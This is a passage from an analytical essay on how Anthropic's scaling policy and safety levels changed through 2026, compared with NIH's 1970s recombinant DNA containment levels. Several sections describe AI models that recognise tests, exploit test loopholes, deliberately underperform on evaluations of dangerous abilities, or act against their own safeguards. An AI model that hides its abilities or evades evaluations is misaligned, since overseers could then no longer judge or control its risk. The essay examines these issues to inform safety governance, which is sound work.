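Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause is conditional. The company promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet show that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company may pause in other circumstances. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly on the ground that other companies' models already pose similar risks, an argument the 2023 footnote ruled out, provided that it explains the comparison publicly. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,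 a body that oversees the company, must approve it.

### Criticism and a partial defence

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction was rather negative. The loss of the pause troubled them most. A company that stops work sends a signal that governments and rivals can hardly ignore, and a Risk Report that admits the danger is unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would weaken their own promises without adding the new reports.

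But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the promise had always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it greatly, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Even so, many people thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

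They came to think that admitting the constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and the Roadmap said more about how the company would reach stronger ones than the old policy had ever said about ASL-4. They also report an argument that the old levels gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have committed it to expensive safeguards or a pause.

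That argument supports the change less than it appears to. If an outside body had decided when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could have kept its levels without having an incentive to stay quiet. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, and that meanwhile it is "grading its own homework". They suggest other promises it could have made alone without giving up much, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's goals or holding a board vote before releasing its most capable models. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for it.

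### What is left of the levels

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in early November. According to an appendix, Anthropic now uses ASLs to distinguish the safeguards it maintains for existing models. The list of thresholds mentions only ASL-3, and only for weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections at the lower weapons threshold. At the higher one, where a model could substitute for the few experts able to design a new weapon, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

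The other two thresholds have no ASL. The first concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit serious sabotage. Anthropic promises to describe this risk and how it is monitored in its Risk Reports. The second concerns the automation of AI research. A company crosses this threshold if AI could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects progress at double the earlier rate that is plausibly due to automation and likely to speed up further. Anthropic has revised this definition three times in 2026 and admits that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

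In August, Anthropic's Risk Report put the company below the research threshold, though with less confidence than before, SiliconANGLE reported. The evaluation group METR, which had advised on the first RSP as ARC Evals, then examined the company's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

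Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The determination also does not apply to any particular model. One day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. In 2023 a model's dangerous abilities determined its level, but here the company has crossed a threshold because of how fast its models are improving, and the policy has no higher ASL to bring into force.

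On 30 November Anthropic paused only the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security work could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay is six weeks, but chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

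### Other companies and the law

Eleven other companies had adopted policies of this kind by early 2026. The two best known of these use tiers, but neither gives a model a single overall level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, which it applies separately to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for each kind of danger and calls for tighter security or limits on use when a model reaches one.

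Governments have adopted the idea that developers should publish a safety policy, but not the safety levels. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 calls for developers to set thresholds, which they may arrange in tiers.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Signatories define their own tiers of risk for each danger, including at least one their model has not reached, or explain what other criteria they use. The code therefore keeps a little of Anthropic's 2023 promise to describe the next level before reaching it.

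## Where does the comparison with laboratory containment fail?

The comparison fails on three points. Nobody can look up an AI model's level before building it. Rules for closed laboratories do not fit a model that anyone can download. And developers have no test comparable to the survival limit that NIH set for weakened bacteria. The other differences are smaller, and on one point the P levels are a closer precedent than the biosafety levels that Anthropic cited.

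David Manheim's online essay *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* is the broadest case against the comparison, and covers biological risk in general. Manheim argues that pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, while AI could do damage through computer systems, governments, infrastructure and the economy, few of which were built to withstand such an attack. Biology also has decades of accident prevention, a treaty against biological weapons and agencies that collect reports of disease. Manheim found almost nothing equivalent in AI, but this part of the essay has dated because California, New York and the EU now have rules for the largest developers.

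Some commenters disputed the biology. One pointed out that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call immunology well understood. Manheim replied that the field at least has accepted ways of finding an answer, even if they are expensive, but that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

A commenter named Steve objected to the whole approach, arguing that any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so a difference matters only when someone's argument depends on it. Manheim partly conceded, suggesting a new title that called the analogy "often" unhelpful and accepting narrow uses, such as citing COVID-19 to explain why exponential growth calls for early action. But Manheim still opposed the general claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. Steve's test is the better way to judge the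 P levels, because the scheme had several separate parts and a difference that rules out one may not rule out the others.

### Hazards that do not exist yet

Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that the highest biosafety levels cover particular germs that already exist, while its own higher AI safety levels were for systems that nobody had built. The company called this "building the airplane while flying it". It also expected to need levels beyond ASL-4, whereas the biosafety scale stops at four.

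This objection mostly does not apply to the P levels, because NIH was also writing rules for organisms that nobody had made. NIH wrote in its 1976 environmental impact statement that it knew of no case in which recombinant DNA had produced a hazardous agent, and it called the hazards "purely speculative".

In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace asked how closely the 1975 conference resembled work on AI safety. She found them alike in most of the ways that make such work hard: the threat was fairly new, the predictions were complicated, and mistakes could be too harmful to learn from. She thought AI was more novel, because doctors would still respond to a new disease with gloves and quarantine, while nobody has a standard response to total unemployment or government by machines. The biggest difference was timing, since Asilomar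 dealt with experiments that scientists already wanted to do, while AI safety work in 2015 was mostly about dangers at least fifteen years away. That gap has narrowed, because companies now apply their safeguards to models they are about to release.

The novelty of the hazard limits the comparison only at the upper levels. NIH could draw on P4 facilities that engineers had already built for the most dangerous known germs, and it could cite evidence that well-trained staff had worked with such germs in sealed cabinets without exposure. Anthropic had no proven facility to copy for ASL-4 and expected that adequate security would take new research and several years of planning.

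### Finding the level in advance

In 1976, a biologist could look up the required containment in a table before starting work. NIH listed ten factors that affected the danger, including whether the source of the DNA made toxins, how well the host survived outside the laboratory and how closely the source was related to humans. A scientist could know most of these factors without making the new organism.

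An AI developer has to train a model, at least in part, before it can measure what the model can do. In 2023 Anthropic planned to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods). To look for early signs of self-copying, it would set the model tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a fake version of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A 10 per cent success rate counted as a pass, since developers can probably improve on that easily. If a model had already overshot the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

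These tests can miss dangerous abilities, partly because a model, unlike a bacterium, may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper limit on a model's abilities. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may decline a task it could perform, and a half-trained model may do worse than the finished one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

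One defence of the comparison is that the 1976 tables were also partly guesswork, and AI companies can make rough predictions too. Anthropic planned to forecast each model's abilities before training it, though it did not treat the forecasts as binding. AI companies can also follow the current biosafety manual's advice to use safeguards that may be stricter than necessary when there is too little information to judge the risk, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

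Caution of this kind helps after a test has given an unclear answer, but it cannot replace the test. The comparison therefore fails on how levels are assigned. An AI company has to be ready to stop halfway through a project, which a biologist who could look up the containment level in a table seldom had to do. The principle that safeguards should match the estimated risk still applies.

### Accidents and attackers

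Biologists distinguish biosafety, which prevents accidents, from biosecurity, which prevents theft and deliberate misuse. The P levels were about biosafety. According to Grace, David Baltimore told the opening session at Asilomar that military uses were outside the meeting's scope, although one working group still recommended a treaty to ban them. NIH gave deliberate misuse one paragraph in its 1976 statement. There, NIH called problems such as theft by saboteurs hypothetical and quoted a government lawyer's opinion that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited making weapons with recombinant DNA.

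Theft and misuse are central to the AI safety levels. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A barrier that fails one time in a hundred may be good enough against accidents, but an attacker will search for that failure and repeat it.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the same research centre as Williams and Freund, suggests a reply, although it is about the use of AI in biological work. Many measures help prevent both accidents and misuse. Tracking dangerous materials mainly prevents theft, but it also ensures that only trained people handle them. Near-miss reports and physical containment mainly prevent accidents, but they can also expose work that breaks the rules. GovAI treats biosafety as the foundation for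 other defences, not a replacement for them.

The same overlap probably exists in AI, where restricting access to the weights protects against careless employees as well as spies. So despite this difference, the P levels are a reasonable model for containment, but they don't show how to decide which of a customer's requests to refuse.

### Models as products

The 1976 rules banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms, whereas AI companies build models for the public to use. With a hosted model, such as Claude, customers send requests to computers the company controls, and the weights stay private. The company can look for misuse and correct a fault for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall them or make users install a correction. People can also remove the safeguards by training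 the model further.

Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For hacking, the gap was four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute. So even if a company contains its own model perfectly, it may delay public access to similar abilities by only a few months.

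Anthropic foresaw part of the problem in 2023. It required expert testers to attack an ASL-3 model in every form that users would get. It warned that a model with open weights might never pass, because the testers could remove its safeguards with further training.

Biologists have also had to deal with release. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of a later Asilomar meeting, observes that much of the thinking from the 1975 meeting equated safety with physical containment. That approach does not necessarily work for modified crops or for microbes meant to clean up pollution. These organisms are intended for use outside the laboratory, so containment levels were the wrong tool for them.

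The comparison therefore fails for open-weight models, because no one can contain the weights once they are public. It still partly holds for hosted models, since the developer's rules for storing the weights resemble laboratory rules, but the rules for customers need a different precedent.

### Measuring how well containment works

NIH set a survival limit of one in 100 million for EK2 biological containment. AI developers have no equivalent figure for how likely a model is to escape, or to cause harm if it does.

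Grace shows why the size of the reduction matters with an example in which organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures halve the problem if the organisms cause stomach aches, but only delay the disaster by about a month if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation.

Biologists could also expect natural selection to help with containment. NIH argued that foreign genes usually burden a bacterium. It calculated that if a new organism made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival, it would fall to one in a million after 207 generations. At one generation an hour, that would take between eight and nine days. Selection seems more likely to work the other way for AI models, since people copy and run the most capable ones.

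A model might also act against its own safeguards. Anthropic warned in 2023 that an ASL-4 model could be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests. The security measures Anthropic sketched for ASL-4 were meant to make stealing the model too costly for a state, even with the model's help. The company also wanted positive evidence that such a model would not try to undermine safety measures, but said this evidence was generally impossible to obtain at the time.

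The bacterial figure was less reliable than it looked, because the weakened strains turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. AI has a rough counterpart to a weakened host. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model is less able to do harm even without its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added later, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Fredrickson faced a similar trade-off, because weakened bacteria might be too weak to work with.

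Filtering weakens a model, but developers would still need a trustworthy test of how weak it had become. Unlike a bacterium in a survival test, a model might deliberately do poorly in a test of dangerous abilities. The comparison with the EK levels therefore fails for now. The comparison with the P levels also weakens as models become more capable, because P4 rooms were built for organisms that could not plan an escape.

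### Who sets the rules

A public funder set the P levels, while AI companies write their own safety policies. Anthropic's first policy let the company change its rules with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The scientists who drafted the 1976 rules worked in the field they were regulating, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Some commentators asked for a scientific committee that included people who did not do recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson added members from other disciplines but kept the active researchers because he thought their expertise was essential.

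Grace found signs that self-interest affected scientists' judgment. Berg, Singer and James Watson all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe even when they agreed that others' might not be. Robert Pollack, whose complaint had led Berg to put off an early experiment, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. Many participants at Asilomar also hoped to head off outside regulation. On the last night, a law professor's talk on legal liability frightened them and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

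The P levels were also voluntary for companies that took no NIH money. According to Johnson, most industries had decided to comply by 1982. Grace reports that companies followed the rules more rigorously than most academic institutions did. Companies also had more money to spend on safety.

This gives some support to voluntary rules, but AI companies may not behave the same way. Laboratory workers were the most likely to catch an infection, and Manheim notes that biologists generally accept safety rules because the rules protect them. An AI researcher faces no comparable danger from a stolen model, so precautions that are only advised in biology may need to be legally required in AI. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspected that scientists would find a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today, because the field was small then and competition and commercial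 pressure have since grown.

The two schemes also differ in who can change the rules. A drug company in 1980 could ignore the P levels, which were voluntary for it, but could not lower them, whereas Anthropic can change its own policy. This difference limits the comparison but does not invalidate it, because both schemes relied on insiders to judge the danger.

### Why the rules became looser

The laboratory and AI schemes both became less strict within a few years. The 1976 Guidelines allowed looser rules only after a "substantiated change" in the assessed risk or the methods. NIH did not clearly meet that standard in 1978, when it relied largely on expert opinion, but it did argue that the hazard was smaller than scientists had feared.

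Anthropic made an argument of this kind in 2024, when it decided that early signs of self-copying did not require ASL-3 safeguards. It made larger changes in 2026, mainly because of ambiguous tests and competition. Neither reason implies that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought.

Competition did play a part in 1976, when NIH considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA research. It argued against doing so because the work could continue with other money, American biology might lose its lead, and the United States would have less influence over safety standards abroad. Anthropic has argued similarly against pausing alone. But Anthropic used the argument to withdraw a promise, whereas NIH used it against a total ban while introducing rules stricter than Asilomar's.

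The two sets of levels can be compared despite this difference, but the history of the P levels is no reason to feel reassured about Anthropic's changes. Looser rules for recombinant DNA turned out well because the organisms were mostly harmless, and nobody has shown that the most capable AI models are mostly harmless too.
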